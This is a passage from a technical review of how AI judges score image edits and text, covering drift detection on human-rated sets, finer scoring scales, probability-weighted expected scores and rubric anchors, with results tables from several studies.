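This switch couldn't have produced a false report that the product had declined, because the second monitor responds only to falling scores. A harsher judge is a better test of attribution. When the researcher told the judge to reserve top marks for flawless work, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on assistant replies and in all 120 on summaries. Half of these runs also contained a real decline in the product, but "judge" still counted as the correct verdict. A team would have to restore the judge's scale before it could find that decline.

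With too few human-rated items, the method attributed score changes to the wrong source. In a simulation with 50 items and one rescoring per 20 outputs, the judge caused all 60 changes, but the method attributed 48 of them to the product.

The method also relies on the human ratings remaining a valid standard. Because it pools all topics, it could miss a judge that has changed on only one kind of item. The false-alarm guarantee treats g₀ as exact because the method stores the original scores. If a live judge scores the same item differently each time, g₀ is an estimate, and even a small error in it could trigger a false alarm over a long enough run. Scoring the fixed set several times at the start would reduce that risk. A fixed set cannot detect the drift described in *PromptOps*, where the judge stays the same but the cases change, so the set also needs new human-rated cases from time to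 time.

### A detection protocol for image edits

Nobody has yet tested all of these checks together on a judge of image edits, but they fit into one procedure.

1. **Build a fixed set of human-rated edits that covers the whole scale.** It should include failures and near-perfect edits, several types of instruction and the output of several editors. To detect an average shift of d points between two versions 90% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the set needs about 10.5 × (s/d)² edits, where s is the standard deviation of the score changes. If s is 1.5, a half-point shift takes 95 edits and a one-point shift takes 24.

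2. **Submit the unedited source image as if it were an edit.** The correct answer is known without human ratings, provided that the instruction asks for a visible change. Instruction adherence should be at the bottom of the scale and preservation at the top, and VIEScore's rule should give an overall score of zero. GPT-4o mini's failure to flag 90 of 93 fully undone edits shows that a model can get this wrong. Edits that are a quarter and half undone then show whether the score falls as more of the requested change disappears.

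3. **Repeat identical queries on the same day and again later.** The first comparison measures the judge's own noise, and the second shows whether the scale has moved by more than that. It helps to record the exact model version, the prompt and the image settings each time. Averaging several replies makes a score steadier, but it doesn't remove an offset.

4. **Report the signed error at each level of quality.** Opposite errors can cancel in the overall average. To keep regression to the mean from exaggerating them, *LLM Judges as Raters* groups essays by one person's rating and measures the error against another's. When comparing two versions of a judge on the same edits, one set of ratings is enough, since any luck in the ratings affects both versions equally and cancels out.

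Zhang and Yang propose acting on such results in a fixed order, using about 200 calls to the new judge. If more than half of its scores are identical, or it barely separates good items from bad ones, they advise against using it. If its ordering of items agrees with the old judge's less than either judge's ordering agrees with its own on a repeat run, they recommend rescoring everything with the new judge or keeping the old one. If only the level has moved, and more than 10% of items fall on a different side of the pass mark, they recommend recalibrating the scores. They chose these thresholds after seeing part of their data, but the thresholds have since given a sensible diagnosis for two other pairs of judges. For one pair, GPT-5.4 and its replacement GPT-5.5, they predicted a change in level from 48 proposals. The larger pool confirmed the change, though it was 0.73 standard deviations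 rather than 0.45.

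## Finer scoring scales

When a judge gives two edits the same score, the score doesn't show which is better. A scale with more steps could prevent some of these ties. For example, a judge limited to whole numbers from 0 to 10 may give two good edits an 8 each, but on a scale of 0 to 25 it could give them 20 and 21.

Ties are common enough for a finer scale to matter. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, score pairs of edits from 0 to 10. The edit that experts preferred got the higher score in 58.3% of pairs and the lower score in 18.2%, and the two edits tied in the other 23.5%.

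Judges of text can produce even more ties. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), Llama 70B rated both answers in each pair from 1 to 5. The answer GPT-4 preferred scored higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so about 42% were ties. For InternLM2.5 20B, 69% were ties. Scores still bunched together on a scale of 1 to 10, where preferred answers often got more than 8 and rejected answers only slightly less.

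A scale with more steps can separate close edits, but there is no reason to expect it to reduce an offset. In the invented example, the judge scored four edits from 7 to 8.5 when people rated them from 2 to 8, and its two middle scores tied after rounding to whole numbers. On a whole-number scale of 0 to 25, its scores become 18, 19, 20 and 21, which removes the tie. Converted back to the original scale, these are 7.2, 7.6, 8 and 8.4, which is still 2.8 points too high on average. The mean squared error falls only from 11.5 to 11.0.

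Rounding to steps of width h typically adds about h²/12 to the mean squared error, or 0.08 for whole points. GPT-5-mini's ratings of the HumanEdit photos had a mean squared error of 1.75 on a seven-point scale. If the model rounded to whole points, removing the rounding would have cut that error by only about 5%.

### The range test in EditScore

The main evidence for finer scales in image editing comes from EditScore, a family of judges that Luo and colleagues trained on scores from GPT-4.1. They also built a test for such judges, EditReward-Bench. (A separate project, *EditReward* (2025), gave its own benchmark the same name, so published results "on EditReward-Bench" can refer to either.)

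Experts ranked sets of five edits, drawn from 11 editing models, on prompt following, consistency and overall quality. Two experts discussed each set until they agreed, and could put edits of similar quality in the same tier. A ranking with one edit in first place, two tied for second and two tied for last gives eight pairs with a clear winner. The benchmark has 3,072 such pairs: 944 for prompt following, 890 for consistency and 1,238 for overall quality. In a check on part of the data, the rankings from one pair of experts matched the majority view at least 97% of the time on average.

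Luo and colleagues then varied the top of the scale in VIEScore's prompts. The table shows pairwise accuracy on overall quality.

| Judge | 0 to 10 | 0 to 20 | 0 to 25 | 0 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.691 | 0.701 | 0.705 | 0.689 |
| GPT-5 | 0.730 | 0.760 | 0.755 | not reported |
| EditScore-7B | 0.605 | 0.657 | 0.659 | 0.629 |

They chose a 0 to 25 scale, but the results for 20 and 25 are too close to show which is better. They attribute the drop at 30 to the difficulty of predicting a number over a very wide range.

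Widening the scoring scale from 10 to 25 led GPT-4.1 to order 17 more of the 1,238 pairs correctly. This could easily be noise. Another table in the same paper, with the same caption as the main results, lists GPT-4.1's accuracy as 0.695 instead of 0.705, and that difference is equal to most of the gain. EditScore-7B's improvement of about 67 pairs is more convincing.

The benchmark also favors finer scales in how it counts pairs. It treats a tie in the judge's scores as an error but leaves out pairs that the experts considered equal, so a judge loses nothing by giving those edits different scores. In Li and colleagues' test, adding a tiny random number to every score would have broken all the ties and raised accuracy from 58.3% to about 70%, without making the scores any more informative. A judge could match EditScore-7B's gain of 5.4 percentage points by breaking ties at random in 11% of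 pairs. The published accuracies don't separate ties from wrong rankings, so they can't show how much of the gain reflects real differences in quality.

The benchmark also cannot measure absolute calibration, because the experts only ranked the edits and gave no scores to compare with the models'. As in VIEScore, the prompts describe only the ends of the range, so a 15 out of 25 has no clearer meaning than a 6 out of 10.

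Two of the paper's examples show errors that a finer scale can't fix. The instruction "Make the man handsome" produced slightly smoother skin. EditScore reported no visible difference and gave 0 out of 25 for following the instruction, which made the overall score 0. A finer scale doesn't help if the judge misses the difference. Another instruction was to remove a radiator and turn a black and white cat brown. The radiator disappeared, but the cat had severe orange artifacts. EditScore still gave 22 out of 25 for following the instruction.

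### Reasoning first and averaging four runs

Luo and colleagues also asked the judge to write its reasoning before the score. Compared with giving only a score, this raised accuracy from 0.695 to 0.705 for GPT-4.1, from 0.741 to 0.755 for GPT-5, and from 0.621 to 0.659 for EditScore-7B.

Averaging had a larger effect. The researchers ran the judge four times on the same edit, with random variation in its replies, and took the mean score.

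| Judge and criterion | One run | Mean of four runs |
|---|---|---|
| EditScore-7B, prompt following | 0.592 | 0.722 |
| EditScore-7B, consistency | 0.591 | 0.720 |
| EditScore-7B, overall quality | 0.659 | 0.727 |
| EditScore-72B, prompt following | 0.635 | 0.755 |
| EditScore-72B, consistency | 0.586 | 0.735 |
| EditScore-72B, overall quality | 0.703 | 0.763 |

Luo and colleagues explain the gain by the different perspectives in the four rationales. Averaging also makes the scale finer, because the mean of four whole numbers can fall on a quarter point. (An expected score, computed from the judge's token probabilities, is finer still and needs only one run.)

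Overall quality may have improved least because it had fewer ties for averaging to break. VIEScore's rule combines two sub-scores, which allows 226 different overall scores if both sub-scores are whole numbers from 0 to 25. Prompt following and consistency each rely on a single sub-score with only 26 possible values, so they should produce more ties.

Ties probably also explain some of the accuracies below 0.5. Random guessing gives 0.5 only when there are no ties, so Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy of 0.435 on consistency is not necessarily worse than chance, although Luo and colleagues describe it that way. On portrait beautification, where edits are often subtle, EditScore-7B's accuracy rose from 0.284 with one run to 0.569 with four.

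Averaging can also take less compute than using a larger judge. Four runs of EditScore-7B were more accurate on overall quality than one run of EditScore-72B (0.727 against 0.703). On the same four graphics processors, the small judge still scored about four times as many edits per second.

The choice of judge affects accuracy more than the scoring range does. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, report an accuracy of 0.841 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same test of overall quality. That is 0.136 above GPT-4.1, whose accuracy varied by only 0.016 across the four ranges. Their own judge, which has nine billion parameters and writes a checklist for each edit before scoring it, reached 0.773.

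### Does a wider spread train better editors?

A finer scale might also help when a judge's scores serve as rewards for training an editor. Luo and colleagues trained two versions of EditScore-7B on the same subset of edits, one with GPT-4.1's scores as labels and the other with GPT-5's. They then used each version to train the editor OmniGen2.

| | GPT-4.1 labels | GPT-5 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the labeling model | 0.705 | 0.755 |
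| Standard deviation of its scores | 3.31 | 2.94 |
| Accuracy of the trained judge | 0.637 | 0.638 |
| Standard deviation of the trained judge's scores | 2.87 | 2.53 |
| Trained editor, scored by GPT-4.1 | 6.38 | 6.29 |
| Trained editor, scored by GPT-5 | 5.83 | 5.77 |

GPT-5 ordered edits more accurately, but both models gave a higher score to the editor trained with GPT-4.1's more widely spread labels. Luo and colleagues conclude that the spread of the rewards can matter more than the accuracy of the labels. The two trained judges were equally accurate, so this is a fairly direct test of spread. The effect is small, though, with the editors less than a tenth of a point apart on GEdit-Bench's 10-point scale. In the paper's main comparison, OmniGen2 scored 6.28 before training, so the editor trained with GPT-5's labels had hardly improved.

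Stretching the scale wouldn't produce this effect. The training method compares several attempts at the same instruction by subtracting their average reward from each reward and dividing by their standard deviation, so doubling every score changes nothing. A wider spread can help only if the judge separates these attempts more clearly relative to its own noise. The published standard deviations don't show whether it did, because they may also include differences between instructions.

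Later evidence makes the benefit look less certain. Bai and colleagues trained the editor SenseNova-U1.5 under the same settings, once with their own judge and once with EditScore-72B. After 300 steps, the spread of rewards among attempts at the same instruction had fallen by 14.9% with their judge and by 50.5% with EditScore. The final editors scored almost the same, with 4.52 and 4.51 on ImgEdit-Bench and 8.33 and 8.31 on the English part of GEdit-Bench.

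Scores can also spread out because of a flaw in the training reward. Bai and colleagues first trained their judge with a reward that kept rising as the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected outputs widened. The scores moved toward opposite ends of the scale even when the pair was already in the right order. They switched to a reward that stops rising once the gap passes a set margin.

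### Two levels or five

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MT-EditFlow*, compared much coarser scales. They trained editors to carry out three instructions in a row, with Qwen3-VL-8B judging whether each edit followed its instruction. They tried three rewards:

- 1 if all three edits succeeded, and 0 otherwise
- the average of three yes-or-no scores
- the average of three scores from 1 to 5

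The five-level scores gave the strongest and steadiest improvement. The average of yes-or-no scores worked less well, and the all-or-nothing reward made the editor worse.

The all-or-nothing reward fails because successes are too rare. If each of the three edits independently has a 30% chance of success, all three succeed in only 2.7% of attempts, so about 65% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success. Every attempt in such a group gets the same reward, so the editor learns nothing from comparing them. Five levels give partial credit, so the rewards are less likely to be equal.

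Because the five-level prompt also describes what each score means, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of levels. Huang and colleagues measured success by the judge's rewards on held-out edits, so the result concerns how useful the scores are in training and doesn't show that a 4 from the judge matches a 4 from a person.

The judge also didn't use all the available steps. Three scores from 1 to 5 can add up to any of 13 totals, from 3 to 15. In one training run, about 26% of attempts got the minimum of 3, most of the rest got between 9 and 15, and only seven or eight totals were common.

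When a program adds two scores, the one with the wider spread has more influence on the sum. In one analysis, the variance of the rewards for following the instruction was 5.8 times that of the rewards for preserving the rest of the image, so the instruction rewards dominated the sum. Changing one criterion's range can have the same effect. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by standardizing each reward before adding them.

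They also compared direct scoring with a "thinking" mode, in which the judge writes an analysis before the score. Direct scoring sometimes gave high scores to poor edits. With thinking, the average score for poor edits moved closer to 1, the correct score, but repeated scores varied more. Using the thinking mode in training also produced a better editor. These results are evidence of a smaller offset, at least on clear failures. The scale was the same in both modes, so the improvement came from the change in how the judge reached its score.

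### Why a study of text favored 0 to 5

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* found the best agreement between people and models on a scale of 0 to 5, which appears to contradict EditScore. Twelve graduate students and six language models each rated the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six text benchmarks, covering tasks such as summarization, toxicity and moral judgment. The students used each scale in a separate session, with sessions about a week or more apart.

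The study's measure is the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement. For n items and two columns of scores, it is

ICC = (MS_items − MS_error) / (MS_items + MS_error + (2/n)(MS_columns − MS_error))

The three mean squares measure the variation between items, the difference between the two columns' averages, and the remaining variation. An offset increases MS_columns, which lowers the coefficient. For the invented judge's unrounded scores, the coefficient is only 0.24.

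| Scale | Agreement between people and models (ICC) | Mean absolute error, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.111 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.122 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.115 |

Agreement on 0 to 100, the finest scale, is close to the best, so the results do not show that finer scales are worse. The gap of 0.013 between 0 to 5 and 0 to 100 is smaller than the standard error, which is roughly 0.02 for a coefficient this size. The best scale varied by task, though each task had only 25 items. Agreement was highest on 0 to 10 for MT-Bench, which consists of open-ended questions, and on 0 to 100 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

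Raters could use decimals on all three scales. With one decimal place, a scale of 0 to 5 has 51 possible scores, about twice the 26 whole-number scores on a scale of 0 to 25. The study therefore tested the range of the scales, and its result does not support using fewer steps.

Part of the dip on the 0 to 10 scale came from the human raters. The models agreed with one another slightly better on that scale than on the other two. But among the six male raters, the reliability of the average rating was 0.836 on 0 to 10, compared with 0.904 on 0 to 5 and 0.898 on 0 to 100. The six female raters were about as consistent on 0 to 10 as on 0 to 5.

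Changing the range also does more than convert units. After rescaling, the models' scores on the three ranges agreed closely for moral judgments, with an average coefficient of 0.958, but less well for MT-Bench, at 0.740. The models ran at a temperature of 1, so some of this disagreement may be noise. Still, a new range could move a judge's offset in either direction.

The three studies reach different conclusions because they changed different things and measured different outcomes.

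| Study | Material | What changed | What counted as better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Single image edits | Top of the range, from 10 to 30 | More pairs in the right order, with ties as errors |
| Huang and colleagues | Three image edits in a row | Two levels or five | Higher rewards for the trained editor |
| *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* | Text | Size of the numbers, with decimals allowed | Closer absolute agreement with people |

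The results can all be true of the same judge, because moving from a 0–10 scale to a 0–25 scale could break ties and raise pairwise accuracy while leaving every score too high. In the text study, the human raters changed scales too, but a developer with an existing set of human ratings can change only the judge's range. To choose a range for calibration, that developer would need to run the judge on the same edits with each range, convert the scores to the human scale and compare their offsets from the human ratings.

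## Decimal scores and probability-weighted scores

The term "float-valued rating" covers two methods of giving scores that fall between whole numbers. In one, the judge writes a decimal such as 7.5 in its reply. In the other, the judge is asked for a whole number, and a program calculates a decimal from the probabilities the judge gave to each possible score.

The result of that calculation is the expected score:

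expected score = Σ s × p(s)

Here s ranges over the possible scores, and p(s) is the probability of the token for s. If these probabilities add up to less than 1, because the judge might have written something other than a score, the program first divides each one by their total.

Suppose a judge scores two edits that people rated 5 and 6. For the first edit, it gives the scores 7, 8 and 9 probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. For the second, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The most likely score is 8 for both edits, so they tie. The expected scores are 7.9 (0.2 × 7 + 0.7 × 8 + 0.1 × 9) and 8.1, which put the edits in the right order.

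The scores still average 8, which is 2.5 points too high, and the mean squared error falls only from 6.5 to 6.41. The human ratings are one point apart, but these scores differ by only 0.2.

An expected score equals the average of the scores a judge would give the same edit over many runs at a temperature of 1, so it has the same offset as those scores. It can differ from the most likely score, mainly near the ends of the scale. If a judge assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to scores of 10, 9 and 8, the most likely score is 10 but the expected score is 9.5.

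### G-Eval

In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) used expected scores to grade summaries and chatbot replies. They had noticed that one number, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, often dominated a judge's scores. Their judges also usually wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which caused many ties.

GPT-4's token probabilities weren't available at the time, so the researchers had it score each text 20 times and used the share of replies with each score as an estimate of that score's probability. In the example of the two edits, a single reply for each would give a tie 53% of the time and the right order 32%. Averages of 20 replies would give the right order about 85% of the time.

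On summaries, expected scores raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. GPT-4's Kendall correlation fell from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues argue that ties had inflated the earlier figure. A common version of Kendall's correlation partly discounts tied pairs, so a judge that separates only the easy pairs can score higher than one that also attempts the hard ones.

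### Likeliest score or expected score

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods on models that judge text. Expected scores were more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. The table shows pairwise accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers, when the judge scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 9.

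| Judge | Likeliest score, no reasoning | Expected score, no reasoning | Likeliest score, reasoning first | Expected score, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 60.4% | 63.8% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 64.3% | 64.6% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from breaking ties. When GPT-4o judged without reasoning, its most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the expected score picked the better answer in 72% of those. A tie counts as half a correct answer in this test, so breaking the ties should add about 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.5), or 3.7 percentage points. The actual gain was 4.0. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained.

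Breaking these ties at random would have gained nothing on average, so the probabilities contain information about which of two similar answers is better.

Expected scores helped less when the judge saw several answers at once. For pairwise comparison, Wang and colleagues ran each pair in both orders. If the judge only names a winner each time, conflicting verdicts cancel out, but averaging its probabilities can still pick a winner. An answer that gets 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other averages 0.65 and wins. Averaging raised Llama's accuracy from 68.9% to 74.2%. In a related test that also allowed ties, taking the most likely verdict and taking the mean gave almost the same accuracy, provided they combined the two orders first.

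When GPT-4o ranked whole lists, using the mean slightly lowered accuracy in six of nine comparisons. For lists, the mean did consistently better only on squared error, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that it does better in every setting.

That squared error measures how well the judge's confidence in a preference matches human preferences. Like pairwise accuracy, it does not depend on how high the scores are overall, so these results provide no evidence about inflation.

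### Weighted scores, yes-probabilities and probes

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, the study in which Llama 70B tied on about 42% of pairs, also found that judges' scores were unstable. When a judge scored the same answer ten times, even the most stable models gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time. The study tried three alternatives that don't depend on which token the judge happens to write:

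- the expected score on a scale of 0 to 10
- the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether the answer is good
- a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the judge's internal activations just before it answers

The table compares the first two with ordinary scores from 1 to 10. Accuracy is the average over ten sets of paired answers, with ties broken at random. Correlation is the average Pearson correlation over seven sets of ratings, some from people and some from GPT-4.

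| Judge | Accuracy, plain score | Accuracy, expected score | Accuracy, probability of yes | Correlation, plain score | Correlation, expected score | Correlation, probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
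| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.52 |

For Phi-4, Llama and Selene, expected scores improved pairwise accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points but barely changed the correlation with the ratings.

The comparison isn't fully controlled because the prompts also differed. For plain scores, the judge had to write feedback first and was given descriptions of all ten levels, while for expected scores it had to give a number straight away. The published version of the ten-point prompt also includes an instruction, apparently by mistake, to write an integer between 1 and 5.

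Expected scores made all three Qwen models worse. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* attributes Qwen3 14B's decline to poorly calibrated probabilities, but a likelier cause is how these models tokenize numbers. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, whereas Llama 3 and Phi-4 have a single token for 10. The paper's method uses only the next token's probabilities, so it counts a Qwen model's probability of writing 10 toward the score of 1.

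Suppose such a judge gives 10 a probability of 0.7 and 9 a probability of 0.3. Its expected score should be 9.7, but reading only the first digit gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 9, or 3.4. The best answers would then get some of the lowest scores. This would explain why Qwen3 14B's expected scores had a rank correlation of −0.15 with GPT-5 mini's rankings of answers, compared with 0.40 for its plain scores. The study didn't test this explanation, but the same models' yes-probabilities worked well, which suggests that their probabilities weren't unreliable in general.

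A scale from 0 to 25 would cause the same problem, since a 2 could be a complete score or the start of 20. A single-digit scale avoids this ambiguity.

The yes-probabilities ranked pairs well but usually correlated less with ratings, because most of them were close to 0 or 1. Probes worked for some judges whose token probabilities were unusable. Prometheus, a model trained to grade, didn't follow the prompt for expected scores, but a probe on its activations reached an accuracy of 0.73, compared with 0.66 for its plain scores. Probes require access to the model's internals and a set of answers labeled good or bad.

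The study argues that decimal scores effectively solve the calibration problem because anyone can shift and stretch them without changing their order. But the same is true of whole-number scores, and choosing the right shift still requires human ratings.

### The test on image edits

*UniWorld-V2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of getting a score from a vision-language judge used to train image editors. Annotators compared pairs of edits drawn from 800 edits of 200 image-and-instruction combinations. The table shows how often each method gave the higher score to the edit the annotators preferred.

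| Method | No reasoning | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Written score | 60.82% | 62.37% |
| Expected score, 0 to 5 | 74.74% | 63.40% |
| Probability of yes | 67.01% | not reported |

UnifiedReward, an existing judge trained to score images and other media, reached 65.46%.

The expected score without reasoning did best by a wide margin, but the test was probably small, because all six percentages correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 194. If the test had 194 pairs, the expected score got 27 more right than the written score and 15 more than the probability of yes.

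Ties could account for the whole lead over the written score. Under the paper's definition, a method gets a pair right only if it scores the preferred edit higher, so a tie counts as a miss. If the written scores tied on 54 of the 194 pairs, or 28%, breaking those ties at random would get 27 more pairs right on average. That many ties is plausible on such a coarse scale, given how often Qwen3-VL-8B tied on a scale of 0 to 10.

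The lead over scoring by the probability of yes is better evidence, because that method should rarely produce ties. It suggests that asking the judge for a grade gets more information than asking whether the edit succeeded, though a difference of 15 pairs could still be due to chance.

Reasoning lowered the accuracy of the expected score by 11 percentage points. *UniWorld-V2* suggests that the judge's own reasoning biases it toward a conclusion and makes it rely less on the images. But this should also have lowered the accuracy of the written score, which improved slightly.

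Wang and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both results. Once a judge has written out its reasoning, it tends to settle on one score, so the probabilities hold less information. On their scale of 1 to 9, GPT-4o's score probabilities had an average standard deviation of about 0.8 points without reasoning and 0.3 with it. The written score doesn't use that information, so the loss affects it less.

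This would also reconcile the result with EditScore, where all three judges gave more accurate written scores when they reasoned before scoring. A judge that reasons can recover some of the lost variation by averaging its scores over repeated runs.

*UniWorld-V2* is one of the few studies to compare the level of expected scores with human ratings of edits. Annotators also rated single edits from 1 to 5, and the paper reports that the distribution of expected scores matched that of their ratings most closely. It shows this only in a graph and gives no offset. This is weak evidence of calibration, because two sets of scores can have the same distribution while disagreeing about every edit.

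### Decimals that mean nothing

An expected score has many decimal places, but they don't always reflect a difference in quality. The training method in *UniWorld-V2* generates 12 edits for each instruction and compares their scores. For an easy instruction, such as turning a car red, all 12 may score above 0.95 out of 1. Dividing by the scores' tiny standard deviation then turns differences of a hundredth of a point into large differences in reward.

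The researchers therefore discard groups with a mean above 0.9 and very little variation. Discarding them raised the trained editor's score on GEdit-Bench only from 7.74 to 7.76, which is weak evidence that it helps.

An expected score can also hide the judge's uncertainty. If a judge can't tell whether a shirt has changed from cotton to silk, it may assign a probability of 0.5 each to scores of 0 and 10. The expected score is 5, the same as when the judge assigns all the probability to a mediocre score of 5. A 5 may minimize the expected squared error, but people will probably rate the edit near 0 or 10.

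The judge's uncertainty is only loosely related to disagreement among people. Wang and colleagues compared the spread of pointwise score probabilities with the spread of human verdicts on the same pairs and found rank correlations between 0.14 and 0.24.

Using expected scores can also inflate the result when sub-scores for an image edit are combined. VIEScore's rule takes the smaller of two sub-scores. Suppose the judge is split evenly between 0 and 10 for editing success and is certain of a 5 for overediting. Both expected scores are 5, so the combined score is 5. But the smaller sub-score would be 0 in half of the judge's possible replies and 5 in the other half, for an average of 2.5.

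### When the probabilities are missing or too certain

Only some closed models provide token probabilities. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses GPT-4o's to grade language models' answers for harmfulness on a scale of 0 to 100. If the judge gives "30" a probability of 60% and "40" a probability of 40%, the answer scores 34. When a model doesn't provide probabilities, one can sample many replies instead, as G-Eval did, at many times the cost.

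An expected score is also little better than a whole number when the judge puts nearly all the probability on one score, as Gemini 2.5 Flash usually did in Kumar and colleagues' study. Averaging cannot correct a judge that gives almost everything the top score, either.

In *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language judge on human ratings of images from early versions of Stable Diffusion, using expected scores in both training and testing. Because the judge had learned its scale from these older images, it gave most high-quality images from newer models the maximum score, and its choices between them were close to random.

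### Decimals written by the judge

A judge can write a decimal score without anyone needing access to its probabilities. *RPC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about research papers, compared decimal and whole-number scores from three language models judging text. Decimal scores agreed better with human assessments, while whole-number scores were more clustered and less sensitive to small differences in quality. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* allowed decimals on every scale, so it doesn't test whether they work better than whole numbers.

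The judges in *RPC-Bench* evidently used the extra precision, unlike the older models in G-Eval, which mostly gave whole numbers even when asked for decimals. But a judge may still favor round numbers. Wang and colleagues tested a scale of 1 to 99, which offers the same choices as 0.1 to 9.9 with one decimal place. On one set of answers, GPT-4o gave multiples of 5 an average probability of 0.036 each, and the numbers next to them an average of 0.002 each. Multiples of 5 therefore received about two thirds of the total probability.

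Whether the finer scale helped depended on reasoning. These are the results on RewardBench for the likeliest score, which is the number the judge would normally write:

| Judge | Ties, 1 to 9 | Ties, 1 to 99 | Accuracy, 1 to 9 | Accuracy, 1 to 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no reasoning | 17% | 20% | 84.0% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 13% | 9% | 85.1% | 86.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no reasoning | 35% | 24% | 72.2% | 72.0% |
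| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning first | 27% | 18% | 69.6% | 73.4% |

With written decimals, both judges tied less often and became more accurate when they reasoned first. Without reasoning, neither became more accurate, and GPT-4o tied more often. Expected scores brought larger gains when the judge didn't reason first. Written decimals may therefore suit judges that explain their scores, while expected scores may suit judges that answer immediately.

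No published test appears to compare written decimal scores with whole-number scores on image edits. Such a test would have to keep the judge, the edits and the rest of the prompt the same. Prompts that ask for decimals within described score bands don't isolate the effect of decimals, because the descriptions can also change the scores.

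## Rubric anchors and scored examples

A rubric anchor ties a score to something the judge can observe in the image, whereas adding steps or decimals to the scale only gives the judge more numbers to choose from. For example, a prompt might define 4 out of 10 as an edit where the requested change is present but something else has clearly changed too. The correct score for an edit that turns a shirt to silk but also darkens the background is then 4, which gives a judge that would otherwise have scored it 7.5 a basis for a lower score.

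In the running example, people rated four edits 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the judge scored them from 7 to 8.5. Good anchors could lower the worst edit's score by five points and the best edit's by half a point, which adding steps to the scale could not do.

This works only if the judge notices the darker background and the description matches how people used the scale. If human raters gave such edits a 6, the same anchor would make the judge two points too harsh. The simplest way to avoid a mismatch is to give people and the judge the same descriptions. ImagenWorld did this, and its judge came close to the human level overall, though that doesn't show how the judge would have scored without the descriptions.

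Anchors take several forms:

- Written descriptions define a score, or a band of neighboring scores, in words.
- A label table has the judge choose a label, such as "unchanged", which a fixed rule converts into a number.
- A scored example is another output that appears in the prompt with its score.
- A reference output appears alongside the candidates, and the judge decides whether each candidate is better or worse.

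### Written descriptions in two prompts

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CommerceGen-Studio*, describe a system at Alibaba that turns plain product photographs into the main images of online shop listings. Gemini 3 Flash judges the edited images from 0 to 10 on five criteria, including product fidelity and freedom from artifacts. For each criterion, the prompt describes what earns a 10, a 9, a 7–8, a 5–6, a 3–4, a 1–2 and a 0. It also contains several rules against inflation:

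- Start at 5.0 and move only when visible evidence matches a description, instead of starting at 10 and subtracting.
- Use decimals if needed, but keep 10 rare.
- Give more than 8 only with a stated reason why the image has no material defect.
- Don't assume that small, unreadable text is correct.
- When unsure between two scores, choose the lower one.

The best editors still averaged about 9.6 or 9.7 overall. On one part of the benchmark, GPT-Image-2.5 averaged 9.94 for freedom from artifacts. If the judge used no more than one decimal place, at least a third of those ratings must have been 10s. Either the images were almost flawless or the judge gave 10s too readily, and we can't tell which without human ratings. One open model averaged 4.27, so the judge did use the lower half of the scale, but the three best closed models were within 0.04 points of one another on single-image edits.

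*RULER* (Ran, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses written descriptions to grade drawings that a language model produces as SVG code, a text format for shapes and lines. Claude Opus 4.6 writes a rubric for each drawing request, with six items such as composition and the quality of the main shapes. Each item describes five bands, from complete failure at 0, through partial success starting at 0.4, to excellent work at 0.9 or above. The judge first picks the band that fits the visible evidence, then a decimal within it. A drawing that is only recognizable should get no more than 0.6.

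The item descriptions set the band for weak evidence at 0.1–0.3, but the judge's general instructions set it at 0.2–0.4, so a score of 0.4 could mean either partial or weak success.

Ran and colleagues check the top of the scale. The model that writes a rubric also draws an ideal answer, and they discard the rubric if the judge scores that drawing below 0.9. This removes rubrics that would underrate an excellent drawing, but it doesn't test the middle of the scale.

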